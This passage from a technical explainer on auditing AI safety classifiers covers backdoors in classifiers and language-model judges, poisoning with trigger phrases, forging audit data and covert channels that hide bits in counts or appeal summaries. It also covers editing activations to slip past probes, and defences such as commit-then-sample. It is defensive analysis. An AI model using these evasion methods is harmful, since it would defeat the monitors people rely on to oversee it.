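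| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU features | One hidden layer, random features | Read weights and training data | Planted clique | Change the answer by raising the output |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, compared with a noisy copy | Read weights | Sparse PCA | Set off a chosen response with a trigger |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Read weights, with unlimited computing power | Nothing for the hiding; lattice problems for the key's value | Produce pairs of different inputs with nearly equal outputs |

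### A game that the defender can win

All of these results concern an auditor who inspects the classifier and has to say whether it has a backdoor somewhere. It is easier to look at one particular conversation and ask whether it is setting off a backdoor now. In 2025 Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, worked out when this is possible. They describe it as a game between an attacker and a defender:

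1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest classifier from an agreed family and decides what ordinary inputs look like.
2. Chance picks one ordinary input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a tampered classifier from the same family. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, and it may differ from the honest one on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives. It is either the honest classifier with an ordinary input or the tampered classifier with the trigger.
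5. The defender reads the classifier and says which pair it is.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. How much better a defender can do depends on how flexible the family of classifiers is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a probe that reads two activations divides a plane with a straight line. Lines can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't label any four points in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension is 3. In general, a probe's VC dimension is one more than the number of activations it reads, so it is 4,097 for the probe in the running example.

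Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

Here Θ means "some constant times". The chance approaches 1 only if ε shrinks faster than 1/VC, written ε = o(1/VC). For the probe, 1/VC is 1/4,097, or about 244 conversations in a million. The theorem offers much protection only if the tampering affects far fewer conversations than that.

The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect classifier, fits a new classifier to those labels, and uses it to predict the label of the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the suspect classifier's label. Each sample has to be many times larger than 4,097 for the new classifier to be accurate, but small enough that it probably includes no tampered points, so the method works only when tampered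 points are very rare.

The theorem describes what happens as the VC dimension grows without limit, and it does not give the constant. The group's sketch of the proof suggests a constant of about 15 for this particular method, which allows a rough calculation for the probe:

| Share of conversations on which the tampered probe differs | VC × ε | Chance of winning that the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
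| 1,800 in a million | 7.4 | 50%, by guessing |
| 10 in a million | 0.041 | 50%, by guessing |
| 1 in a million | 0.0041 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000041 | 99.9% |

Even the 94% is less useful than it looks, because the game gives honest and tampered pairs equal odds, while nearly every conversation in a real log is ordinary. In a log of a million conversations with one triggered, the same calculation allows false alarms on up to 4.1% of the ordinary ones, or as many as 41,000. The true number might be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

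A more basic difficulty is that the theorem assumes the trigger is chosen at random. The group added this rule because an attacker who chose the trigger could make a tampered classifier look identical to an honest one. Suppose every classifier in a family flags exactly one password. The honest classifier flags password A, the tampered one flags password B, and the trigger is A. The defender sees a classifier that flags some password and an input that it doesn't flag, just as they would with an honest classifier. The family's simplicity doesn't help, since its VC dimension is only 1. A supplier who wants to protect one customer chooses the trigger, so the theorem gives the auditor no assurance in that case.

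The general method takes exponential time, but the group shows that a defender can work efficiently with any family that a computer can learn efficiently, such as linear classifiers. If one-way functions exist and programmers can scramble code so thoroughly that nobody can tell two programs with the same behaviour apart, no efficient defence works for the whole family of reasonably sized programs, which includes large neural networks.

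A classifier's structure can help defend against backdoors. A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer. A backdoor that affects almost no inputs has to come after many questions, because a random input has only about one chance in a million of reaching a given answer 20 questions deep. The defender can therefore reject any input whose answer lies unusually deep. Nobody has a similarly simple check for large neural networks.

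### Probes, text classifiers and language-model judges

A supplier can hide very little in a linear probe. The proof systems described earlier can show the auditor that the classifier consists of only 4,096 weights and one constant, without revealing the weights. Such a classifier can't contain a signature check, because a single weighted sum is far too simple to perform one. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for networks that, like a probe, begin with a single weighted sum, but it requires the weights in that sum to be random and untrained. A probe with such weights would not recognise requests for malware.

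A supplier could still bias a linear probe, for instance by adjusting the weights so that some unusual topic lowers the score. None of these theorems shows that such a bias would be undetectable. An auditor who reads the weights can work out how any given change in the activations affects the score, but it is hard to know which changes to try. The auditor could also fit a second probe and compare the two, but Kramár and colleagues found that untampered probes vary a lot with their random starting points, so a small bias could be mistaken for this variation.

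The developer could also tamper with the underlying model instead of the probe. If a certain phrase in a harmful request made the model's activations look harmless, the probe would read them correctly and still miss the request. The probe's simplicity doesn't protect against this, because the tampering could be hidden among the model's billions of weights.

Large text classifiers are more exposed. The signature result covers every classifier, so an auditor who can only query one can't rule out a backdoor by testing. It is less clear whether an auditor who can read the weights could rule one out. The random-feature results require a first layer that stays random, but most large text classifiers are trained in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their random-feature result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Nobody has proved whether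 suppliers can hide backdoors in an ordinary text classifier from someone who reads its weights.

The strongest results showing that tampering can be hidden in a language model used as a judge depend on scrambled code. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that these constructions are far too slow for practical use and require even untampered models to contain scrambled programs. An auditor who found such a program in a judge would have good reason to reject it.

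Poisoned training data is a more practical threat to these judges. An attacker adds examples that pair a trigger with the wrong answer, and the model learns the connection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this method can't give an attacker the kind of secret that signatures do. If the poisoned labels are the attacker's only influence on training, the model learned to recognise triggers from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get a working trigger detector. If the rule for triggers is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install the backdoor by poisoning.

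Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the input, the success rates of the attack and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

The result is only partly reassuring. The defender needs many inputs correctly labeled as triggers or non-triggers, but an auditor facing an unknown backdoor has no known triggers. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't apply to suppliers who tamper with the randomness or edit the weights directly.

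### Choosing the random numbers together

The random-feature backdoors need only doctored random numbers, so one remedy is to stop the supplier from choosing those numbers. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and co-author of the 2022 paper, treats whoever supplies the randomness as an adversary separate from the trainer in her talk *On Trust* (2024). The 2022 paper suggests three arrangements: the auditor supplies the random numbers, the supplier proves that it drew them properly, or several parties generate them together. In each case, the supplier must also prove that it trained the classifier with those numbers.

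It seems best for the auditor and developer to generate the random numbers together, because an auditor who supplied them alone could plant a backdoor of its own. Using the commitments described earlier, each side commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and add them. If the numbers run from 0 to 99 and the two sides pick 37 and 85, the sum is 122, and they keep the last two digits, 22. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number. If one side refuses to reveal its number, the other should treat the whole exercise as a failure.

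This remedy doesn't constrain the supplier's other choices. Goldwasser and colleagues write that it suits a supplier who provides only computing power. A supplier who provides expertise also picks the examples, labels and network design, and can follow the agreed method perfectly on examples it has poisoned. Proofs of training are also limited to small networks so far.

A linear probe is much simpler to check. With a small penalty on large weights, the standard fitting method has a single best solution, regardless of the random starting point. Anyone with the same examples and activations can refit the probe and should get the same 4,097 numbers, apart from rounding. The auditor would have to do this where both sides can protect their data, such as in an enclave or on the jointly guarded server. If the numbers match, only the examples could still be disputed.

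### Training the classifier on public data

An auditor who trains the classifier knows where the random numbers came from and who chose the method. If the training examples are public, the developer can inspect them too and repeat the training to check that the auditor hasn't planted anything in the classifier.

But anyone can contribute to public data, including someone who wants the classifier to fail. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments in which a few poisoned examples worked even among many good ones. The researchers trained language models to refuse harmful requests but added examples in which a trigger came before a harmful request and the model complied. Whether the attack worked depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, not on their share of the data. The same was true when they trained OpenAI's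 GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public service.

If safety classifiers behave the same way, an auditor gains little by adding clean data to dilute the poisoned data. Somebody has to check the training examples, which is realistic for the few thousand a probe might need but not for all the data a language model is trained on. An auditor who further trains an open-weight language model also inherits whatever its makers put in.

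Further training can't be relied on to remove an inherited backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size that gives the same answers but can't be changed by gradient descent, the usual training method. An auditor would probably notice that training had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

### Taking a vote

With five closed classifiers from five countries, as the comment mentioned earlier proposes, a backdoor in any one of them would be nearly harmless. Suppose each classifier independently misses 10% of dangerous requests, and a request is flagged if at least three of the five flag it. The vote would then miss about 0.9% of dangerous requests.

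Now suppose two of the suppliers collude and give their customers a phrase that silences both classifiers. A triggered request escapes unless all three honest classifiers flag it, so the chance that it escapes is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The two suppliers' phrase makes a request about thirty times more likely to get through, but doesn't guarantee it. If three suppliers collude, the request always gets through.

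This calculation assumes that the classifiers make errors independently, which is doubtful. If the five firms train on the same public examples, their classifiers will share any poisoned examples and many of the same blind spots. If all five build on the same open-weight language model, a backdoor in that model could stop all of them from flagging harmful requests. In the worst case, where all five miss the same 10% of requests, the vote is no better than a single classifier. The auditor can measure how often the classifiers make the same accidental mistakes, but this is weak evidence of how they would respond to an unknown trigger.

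The vote in Christiano and colleagues' defence works differently. One defender fits many classifiers to answers from a single suspect classifier, so the defence needs no independent suppliers, but it works only when the tampering is extremely rare. No comparable theorem supports votes among suppliers, which rely only on the arithmetic above.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that cleans a classifier whether or not it has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs, a comparison it credits to Or Zamir.

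The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program should multiply its input by 3, but someone has tampered with it so that it returns 0 when the input is 5. To find the answer for 5 without triggering this backdoor, the user picks a random number, say 7, and runs the program on 12 (5 + 7) and on 7. The results are 36 and 21, and their difference, 15, is the correct answer for 5. If the program gets 15% of random inputs wrong, each pair of results contains an error at most 30% of the time. The user can repeat the calculation with many random numbers and take the most common answer.

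For classifiers, the method uses queries that each look like an ordinary input but together determine the answer for the input that matters. The attacker can corrupt the classifier's answers on a few rare inputs, but corrupting them on a large share of ordinary inputs would make the classifier inaccurate, which the auditor can test for. The method needs only black-box access, so it works even if the supplier keeps the classifier's weights secret.

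An older technique, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input and averages the classifier's answers. It protects against small changes to an input if the auditor knows roughly how large those changes can be. But the noisy inputs are all close to the original, and an attacker who has chosen that original can corrupt the classifier's answers to all the inputs near it. Testing the classifier on inputs far from the original avoids this problem.

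The new method depends on the strong assumption that the correct answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial. For yes-or-no inputs, the rule can also be a combination of a few dominant patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The multiplication example worked only because the true answers lie on a straight line. Under this assumption, the method works however the supplier has tampered with the classifier, provided the classifier is accurate on average.

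Linear probes work fairly well, which suggests that a linear rule over a model's activations can roughly describe some hazards. In that case, though, the auditor could fit a new linear probe, and the method would save little work. It would be much more valuable for a large text classifier that the auditor lacks the resources to retrain. But nobody knows of a simple rule that separates dangerous text from harmless text, and if one existed, there would be little need for a large classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems. In her talk the same year, Goldwasser said that reducing the harm from backdoors is "certainly not a solved problem".

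## Should the developer see the classifier and the test data beforehand?

Several defences against a tampered classifier require showing it to the other side. For instance, the developer can read the auditor's training examples and repeat the training, or both sides can study the program before it runs. But a developer that sees the test can prepare for it. If the auditor keeps the test secret, the developer has to run an outsider's classifier on its users' conversations without knowing what the classifier detects.

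In the running example, this conflict can arise over the test data or the probe itself. If the developer supplied the probe, the auditor will want to test it on labelled conversations, some harmless and some dangerous, and must decide whether the developer may see them first. If the auditor brought its own probe, it must decide whether to show the developer the 4,096 weights and the constant.

### Accurate on the test and nowhere else

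*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies what a dishonest company can do if it knows the test data before it commits to a model. The paper assumes the company can train on any data and even set the model's weights by hand. The auditor sees neither the model nor the training data, and relies on a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model did well enough on the test.

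Their example is an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. The auditor demands 95% accuracy, which ought to rule out a model that denies nearly every claim. But the insurer saves money on every denial, so it builds a model that decides the auditor's test claims correctly and denies almost all others. The proof is still sound, but it shows only that the committed model is accurate on the test claims. It doesn't show that the model will be accurate on future claims, which are what the auditor cares about.

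The paper calls this attack data forging. The developer designs its training data around the test records and then trains on it exactly as the rules require, so an extra proof of honest training would also pass. Unlike an outsider who poisons a few examples, the developer can forge all the data.

The group tried the attack on six public datasets, including census and credit records. The audit set usually had 1,000 records, and the group measured each model's real behaviour on other records from the same source.

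| What the auditor measures | On the audit records | On fresh records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a decision tree, in the most extreme result | Over 99% | Under 30% |
| Gap between the sexes in favourable decisions (0 is fair, 1 is the largest possible) | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Share of people a decision tree turns down | Close to an honest model's share | Near 100% |
| Accuracy of a neural network | 88.8% | 69.8% |

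The attack was much weaker on the neural network, even though the group chose a shallow design with very wide layers to encourage memorisation. Their proof that the attack works covers only decision trees. They did not test linear probes, but the VC dimension from the previous section gives some idea of the risk. A probe that reads 4,096 activations can label 4,097 suitably placed records in any way, so it could label all 1,000 records in an audit set correctly and still perform poorly on other data.

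Keeping part of the test secret may not be enough. Luck and colleagues report that the attacks on accuracy and fairness still worked when the company knew only a small fraction of the audit data. They also compared the training data with the audit data using two standard statistical tests, one for differences in averages and one for differences in spread, but neither caught any of the forged datasets. They prove that a family of similar tests would also fail, although some other kind of test might succeed.

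### Nine published schemes

The same paper examines nine published schemes for auditing hidden models and finds six at least partly vulnerable. In three of these, the company chooses the data that the certificate depends on. The papers on the other three do not say when the company sees the test data, but they suggest using public datasets, which a company could study in advance.

Three schemes work. One gives each customer a separate certificate about that customer's own case, and another keeps checking the model's answers to customers after deployment. In the third, by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the client reveals the test set only after the company has committed to its model, the client has committed to the test set, and both have put down a deposit. If the company can't or won't prove that its model reaches the promised accuracy, it loses its deposit.

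Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in the vulnerable schemes is not broken and that the schemes prove what they were designed to prove. But someone who reads that a model is certified as 99% accurate will still draw the wrong conclusion.

### Commit first, then draw the test

The paper's repair is a general procedure called commit-sample-prove. For a probe that the developer supplied, it would go like this:

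1. The developer commits to the probe.
2. The auditor draws labelled conversations at random from the kind of traffic it cares about and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed probe's error rate on those conversations is low enough.

The developer can read every test record in step 2, but by then it can no longer change the probe. zkLLMPoT, the scheme for proving a language model's test scores, already follows this order.

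A random sample can still mislead by bad luck, and the size of the sample determines how often. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the error rate in a sample of n records differs from the true rate by δ or more:

chance ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

If the auditor wants to be within two percentage points with 95% confidence, then δ is 0.02 and the chance must be at most 0.05. This gives

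n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 4,600

As with re-execution, the size of the log makes no difference. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the sample to about 18,400.

The auditor has to set the pass mark somewhat above the error rate it will tolerate. Suppose it will tolerate 5% and sets the margin, δ, at two percentage points. The probe then passes if it gets at most 7% of the sample wrong. With 10,000 records, a probe whose true error rate is 5% or less has at most a 0.1% chance of failing, and one whose true rate is above 9% has at most a 0.1% chance of passing. There is no such guarantee for a probe whose true rate is between 5% and 9%.

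These figures combine all kinds of errors, which is rarely what an auditor of a safety classifier wants. Only the dangerous requests in the sample help the auditor estimate how many such requests a probe misses. If 0.3% of conversations are dangerous, a random sample of 4,600 contains about 14 of them, and the same formula gives a margin of 36 points. To get the original margin, the auditor would need 4,600 fresh dangerous requests, which somebody has to find or write.

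Fresh test data also can't repair a certificate about how a company trained its model. One of the nine schemes certifies differential privacy, which means adding random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person. A company can pass by choosing training data that breaks an assumption behind the guarantee. The scheme uses no test set, so the auditor has no data to redraw. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, but leave the details to future work.

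### Tests wear out

Once the developer has read the test records in step 2, the auditor can't safely reuse them to test the developer's next probe. Luck and colleagues give auditors three options, each with drawbacks: collect new data for every audit, hide the test with secure multi-party computation, or keep auditing the answers that real users get. An enclave can also hide the test, as in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilots.

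Even a hidden test becomes less reliable if the auditor reports too much about the results. Suppose the auditor keeps 10,000 records in an enclave and tells the developer only whether each probe passed. The developer gets ten attempts, and all its probes have true error rates above 9%. Until a probe passes, the developer hears only "fail", so it could have chosen all ten probes in advance. The chance that any of them passes by luck is therefore at most ten times the chance for one, or about 0.7%.

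That argument no longer works if the auditor reports exact scores. The developer can make small changes, keep those that raise the score, and gradually fit its probe to records it has never seen. So an auditor with an expensive test set should report only a verdict, even if the developer has honest uses for the score.

### What a secret classifier could give away

The developer can object that it doesn't know what a hidden test is for. An auditor's probe might secretly measure how many customers ask about a competitor's product. The auditor would then receive that confidential count, along with a valid proof that it was correct. Baker and colleagues warn that verifying treaties between states without enough restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

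A classifier can also leak private information while doing its official job. In the false-alarm trick described earlier, for example, the auditor loses the appeal but still learns about a training technique. Engineers call this kind of leak a covert channel because the information leaves in an output that looks legitimate.

A count can hide more information. Suppose a secret program finds 3,000 dangerous conversations and then adds 64, because the model has 64 layers. It reports 3,064, and nobody else has reason to find that number odd. The auditor, who knows the encoding, learns the number of layers from the last two digits.

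A linear probe inside an agreed counting program is too simple to do this kind of bookkeeping, but a language model with a secret instruction could do it. The developer therefore has more reason to insist on seeing a large classifier than a linear probe, but as the previous section showed, reading a large classifier may not reveal what is wrong with it.

### Putting a limit on the answer

The developer can protect itself without reading the classifier by limiting the classifier's output, ideally to a yes-or-no answer, which is one bit. Under the auditor-in-a-box proposal, recurring checks would release perhaps one bit a week, or 52 bits a year.

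An auditor who abused all 52 bits available in a year could spell out an eleven-letter code name. At that rate, stealing a model with eight billion 16-bit weights, or 128 billion bits, would take about 2.5 billion years. A limit on outputs therefore protects large secrets almost perfectly but does very little for small ones, since a single yes-or-no answer can reveal whether a company uses a certain training technique.

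The limit on leaked information also has to cover everything the auditor can observe. If a run can end in "yes", "no" or no answer, it has three outcomes and can carry about 1.6 bits, or about 82 bits a year with weekly runs. A program that takes longer on some data leaks more, unless the enclave always replies at a fixed time.

Rounding the count of flagged conversations to the nearest thousand leaves 1,001 possible answers, so the count carries about 10 bits instead of about 20. The auditor would lose little, since it could still tell 3,000 from 1,200, which rounds to 1,000. The hidden 64 would disappear. The program could hide its message in the thousands instead, but that would distort the count enough for the developer to notice if it had a rough idea of the true figure. Ordinary code should do the rounding, because both sides can read it.

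Cryptographers have built similar limits into search systems. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2023) presents a framework in which someone with a private set of interests queries a server that holds a large collection of sets. The output is a single bit indicating whether the collection matches those interests.

### Secret lists of illegal images

Messaging and photo services faced the same conflict some years earlier. Many of them look for child sexual abuse images by computing a perceptual hash of each picture and comparing it with a list of hashes of known images. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint designed to stay the same when someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. End-to-end encryption makes this check impossible on the company's servers, because only the sender and the recipient can view the picture.

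Private hash matching can avoid this problem. In 2021 Apple proposed such a design for its photo service and published a description of the protocol. The design is based on private set intersection, which finds the items two parties' sets have in common without revealing the rest. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, a review published on Apple's site, the cryptographer Mihir Bellare writes that users do not learn what is on the list and that Apple learns nothing about photos that are not on it. Apple learns about matches only once a user has more than a fixed number of them.

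The service is like the auditor because it has a secret classifier, and the user is like the developer because they have private data. The design drew widespread criticism over its risks to security, privacy and free expression. Cryptography can hide the list very well, but users then can't check whether someone has added a political cartoon to it.

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed protocols that let the public check such a system while the list stays secret. Each has a plausible counterpart in an AI audit:

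| What the protocol does for a secret hash list | What it could do for an auditor's secret probe |
|---|---|
| Certifies that outside groups have approved the list | Shows the developer that several independent institutes have examined this exact probe and signed its hash |
| Proves that a particular lawful image is not on the list | Proves that the probe does not flag particular harmless conversations |
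| Eventually tells users about false matches | Tells the developer, after a delay, which harmless conversations the probe flagged |

The delayed notice would help deter an auditor from using false alarms to send messages, because the developer would eventually see all the alarms together and might find the pattern.

Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical and efficient, but they also say that technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust the list or the system that runs it. Certification, for example, makes that trust depend on the certifiers, so it doesn't help a user who distrusts all of them.

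### Checking a classifier that stays hidden

If the classifier is an instruction to a language model, the auditor could use the scope check from the auditor-in-a-box design, which compares the instruction with a published policy. The check reports only "valid" or "invalid", so the auditor could show the developer that the instruction covers only cyberattacks without revealing its wording.

This check is only as reliable as the model that performs it. Anyone can download that model, so a dishonest auditor can privately try thousands of wordings until one with a hidden purpose passes. A dishonest developer can use its copy to practise prompt injection, which means placing text in the data that the model follows as an instruction.

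The scope check doesn't work for a probe, because nobody can tell what 4,096 weights measure by comparing them with a written policy. The same order of events that protects the auditor from a forged model could protect the developer here. The auditor would first commit to its probe. The developer would then pick harmless conversations about whatever it fears the probe secretly detects, such as politics or a competitor's product. An enclave would run the probe on those conversations and report whether it flagged any.

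If the developer draws 4,600 such conversations at random and the probe flags none, the developer can be 95% confident that the probe flags fewer than about 0.065% of all such conversations. That would rule out a probe fitted to political opinions, but not one that reacts to a single rare phrase. The enclave should return one result for the whole set, because separate results would help the developer work out what the probe misses.

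### Appeals against false flags

If the developer can't see the classifier, it can't explain in advance why some of its own records will look bad. Suppose the agreed output is whether the classifier flagged more than 1,000 conversations, and it did. The developer knows that one customer runs a training course for security staff, and that the course's exercises look just like requests for help with cyberattacks.

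The auditor-in-a-box design lets the developer appeal a flag. The developer has a set period in which to put more evidence into the enclave, such as the customer's contract, or to propose a further question whose answer would clear the developer. Both sides sign the instructions for judging the appeal, so the developer can't use it to sneak data out and the auditor can't use it to widen the investigation. The designers reason that a developer can produce such evidence only if the flag was wrong, so the two sides can make the classifier more sensitive and accept more false alarms, which the developer can clear up.

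This seems too optimistic. A developer with something to hide has as much reason to produce evidence as an innocent one, and an enclave can't detect a forged contract. Some true explanations also have no documents to support them. More false alarms also make the false-alarm trick easier, since one planted alarm is harder to notice among twenty accidental ones.

A dishonest developer could also keep resubmitting slightly different evidence until an appeal succeeded. To discourage this, the design includes a public ledger, which anyone can read and participants can add to but not edit. The enclave records each appeal and each rejection. When an appeal succeeds, a language model inside the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as "corrected a misspelled name." An honest developer's ledger would show occasional corrections rather than the many rejections produced by repeated attempts to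 find a loophole.

The summary is a weak point because it is free text that leaves the enclave. Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 66 bits, more than a year of weekly yes-or-no answers. If either side could influence the wording, the ledger would be a covert channel with more capacity than the verdict. Replacing the free text with a reason chosen from a fixed list of 16 would cut the summary to four bits.

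### Showing the probe after the commitment

Much of the conflict is about when the developer sees the classifier. For an audit of last month's logs, the auditor can show the developer the probe once the developer has committed to the conversations and the model that produced them. The developer can then read the probe's weights, fit its own probe for comparison and object if something looks wrong, but it can't change what users asked or how the model responded.

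The developer can, however, run the probe privately, find 3,000 flags and only then raise an objection. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on what counts as a good reason to refuse and on who decides. If the developer refuses without a good reason, it could lose something of value, as with the deposit in Kang and colleagues' scheme, and the auditor could report the audit as failed.

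This openness could weaken the following month's audit. A developer that has seen the probe could train its next model so that dangerous requests no longer produce the activations the probe detects. The auditor would then have to fit a new probe. That takes little compute, but a probe fitted to similar examples would probably resemble the old one, so the auditor would need different examples as well.

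Showing a linear probe to the developer after the commitment looks like the better choice, because a probe is easy to replace and the developer gets to see exactly what ran on its users' conversations. A set of several thousand carefully labelled dangerous requests is much harder to replace, so the auditor has good reason to keep it sealed in an enclave and release only a pass or a fail. The developer gives up less by agreeing to this than by accepting a secret probe, because labelled test questions are only inputs and the agreed program controls the output.

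## Is the data given to the classifier genuine and complete?

A developer that commits to its conversations before it sees the probe still chooses which conversations to commit to. It could replace 1,800 malware requests with recipe requests before committing, or fail to disclose a second logging system. A sound probe would then correctly count 1,200 flags in the committed records, but those records would be altered or incomplete.

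Swapped records are a problem of authenticity, which requires that the conversation took place and that the activations came from the stated model reading it. A hidden logging system is a problem of completeness, because the log omits conversations that belong in it. An auditor can test authenticity by examining the records it has, but this won't reveal that others are missing.

### Four things to verify

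Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into four subgoals. Two concern declared uses of computing power, meaning those the developer reports itself, and two concern undeclared ones. They had treaties between states in mind, but the division fits the running example well:

| Subgoal | What the auditor must verify | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared models and outputs came about as claimed | The committed vectors came from this model reading these conversations |
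| 1B | Declared models, data and code have the required properties | The agreed probe flags 1,200 of the vectors |
| 2A | The developer has accounted for all use of its known data centres | No conversation served from those data centres is missing from the log |
| 2B | The developer has no hidden data centres | No conversation ran on machines the auditor has never heard of |

A proof that covers only the probe achieves 1B. Adding a full proof of the model's forward pass, or running the model in an enclave, achieves most of 1A. None of these methods addresses 2A or 2B.

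### Checking one path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a much cheaper route to 1A than a full proof. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each conversation, it also commits to the trace, which is the list of every activation the model computed. The auditor then checks a tiny part of the trace:

1. The auditor picks one number at random from the model's output. In the running example, the output is the vector of 4,096 activations that the probe reads.
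2. The developer opens that number, the numbers in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
3. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the results.
4. The auditor picks one of the feeding numbers at random and does the same again, layer by layer, until the path reaches the text of the conversation.

Each comparison tests one equation:

a = φ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

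Here, a is the activation being checked, a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations that feed into it, the w's are the weights, and φ is a fixed function such as ReLU.

The researchers first considered checking single activations picked at random from the whole network. This worked badly because the traces of two similar models differ mostly in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually fail to tell them apart. A path, by contrast, passes through every layer and ends at the input, which the developer can't alter.

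A full proof has soundness, meaning that a false statement almost never passes. The path check has a weaker property called other-model soundness, meaning that it catches a developer that ran a different model and submitted that model's real trace. This assumes trace separation, which means that two models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations. The paper proves that the chance of such a cheat passing is at most the chance that trace separation fails plus the chance that the test fails to tell two separated traces apart. Both chances are estimated from experiments, so the guarantee extends only to models like the ones tested.

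One experiment compared the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with its chat version, whose weights differ from the original's by about 5%. The check distinguished the two models on every path. The gap was smallest in the earliest layers and largest in the last one. Around the middle, where the probe reads, the gap was less than half its size in the last layer but still easy to measure.

The group also tried to forge traces. In one attack they used gradient descent to search for activations that would fit the real model's weights. In another they swapped the model's most and least likely next words and adjusted the activations to match. No forgery passed in millions of path checks on the language model. On a toy network that classifies irises, the forgeries failed at a tolerance of 0.001, but at about 0.3 they all passed when judged by their average mismatch. An auditor who allows too much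 tolerance for rounding would therefore let forgeries through.

Committing to a trace took milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof of the same model took more than six minutes. The path proof was 3.4 megabytes, nearly twenty times larger than the zkLLM proof.

The method is much weaker against a developer that runs the right model and then edits its output. Suppose one activation has a weight of 0.5 in the probe. Lowering that activation by 4 takes the probe's sum from 3 to 1 and removes the flag. A random path starts at the edited number only once in 4,096 tries. If the developer edits 1,800 conversations this way and the auditor checks one path in every conversation, the chance of catching at least one edit is

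1 − (1 − 1/4096)^1800 ≈ 36%

Ten paths per conversation would raise this to about 99%, but a developer that edited only a few conversations would probably still escape detection. The paper acknowledges this limit and leaves full soundness for language models as an open problem.

The path check also reveals real weights and activations, so it isn't zero-knowledge. A developer with a secret model would agree to it only in a protected place, such as an enclave or the jointly guarded server. But a machine there could re-run the conversation instead, which would catch every edit. The path check therefore looks most useful when the model's weights are already public or the protected machine is too small to run the model.

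The paper's other protocol needs two servers that both run the model, at least one of them honestly. If their answers differ, they repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation until one step remains, which the auditor can check itself. This takes about 32 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. The protocol would suit a model that two rival cloud companies already host, but few developers would give a secret model to a second company just for an audit.

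### Recording a training run

When the auditor wants to run the classifier on training data instead of conversations, the developer could present a clean dataset after training the model on a different one. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to link a finished model to its data by keeping a record during training. Liu and Sharma designed it mainly so that researchers could check the claims in each other's papers.

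The scheme has three parties. The trainer runs the training and may be dishonest. The prover is a program on the trainer's own machine that writes the record, called a tape. The verifier reads the tape afterwards. Training consists of many small updates to the model's weights, and the prover handles each one as follows:

1. It hashes the batch of training text and takes a short fingerprint of the weights before the update.
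2. It takes another fingerprint of the weights after the update.
3. It calculates a random number from the hash of these entries. In the tests, this selected about 1% of updates for checking.
4. If the number selects this update, the prover repeats it from the recorded starting point and compares the results.

The trainer commits to the update before learning whether the prover will repeat it. Each entry is also signed and contains a hash of the previous entry, so nobody can later remove an entry without detection.

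The prover multiplies the weights by fixed vectors to get a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes those numbers to make the fingerprint. A trainer could look for a change to the weights that leaves these numbers, and therefore the fingerprint, the same. Liu and Sharma prove that any such change almost certainly must alter many weights, so comparing a few individual weights will probably expose it.

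The prover also hashes every short run of consecutive tokens in the training text. Someone with a particular document can hash its runs in the same way and look for them on the tape, which shows whether the document was in the declared data. This works only for exact wording, so a paraphrase of a dangerous document would go unnoticed. The hashes also let anyone with both the tape and a private message find out whether the developer trained on that message.

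Keeping the tape added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory on a model with 2 billion weights, the largest tested. That model is about 200 times the size of the largest network in the zero-knowledge proofs of training mentioned earlier.

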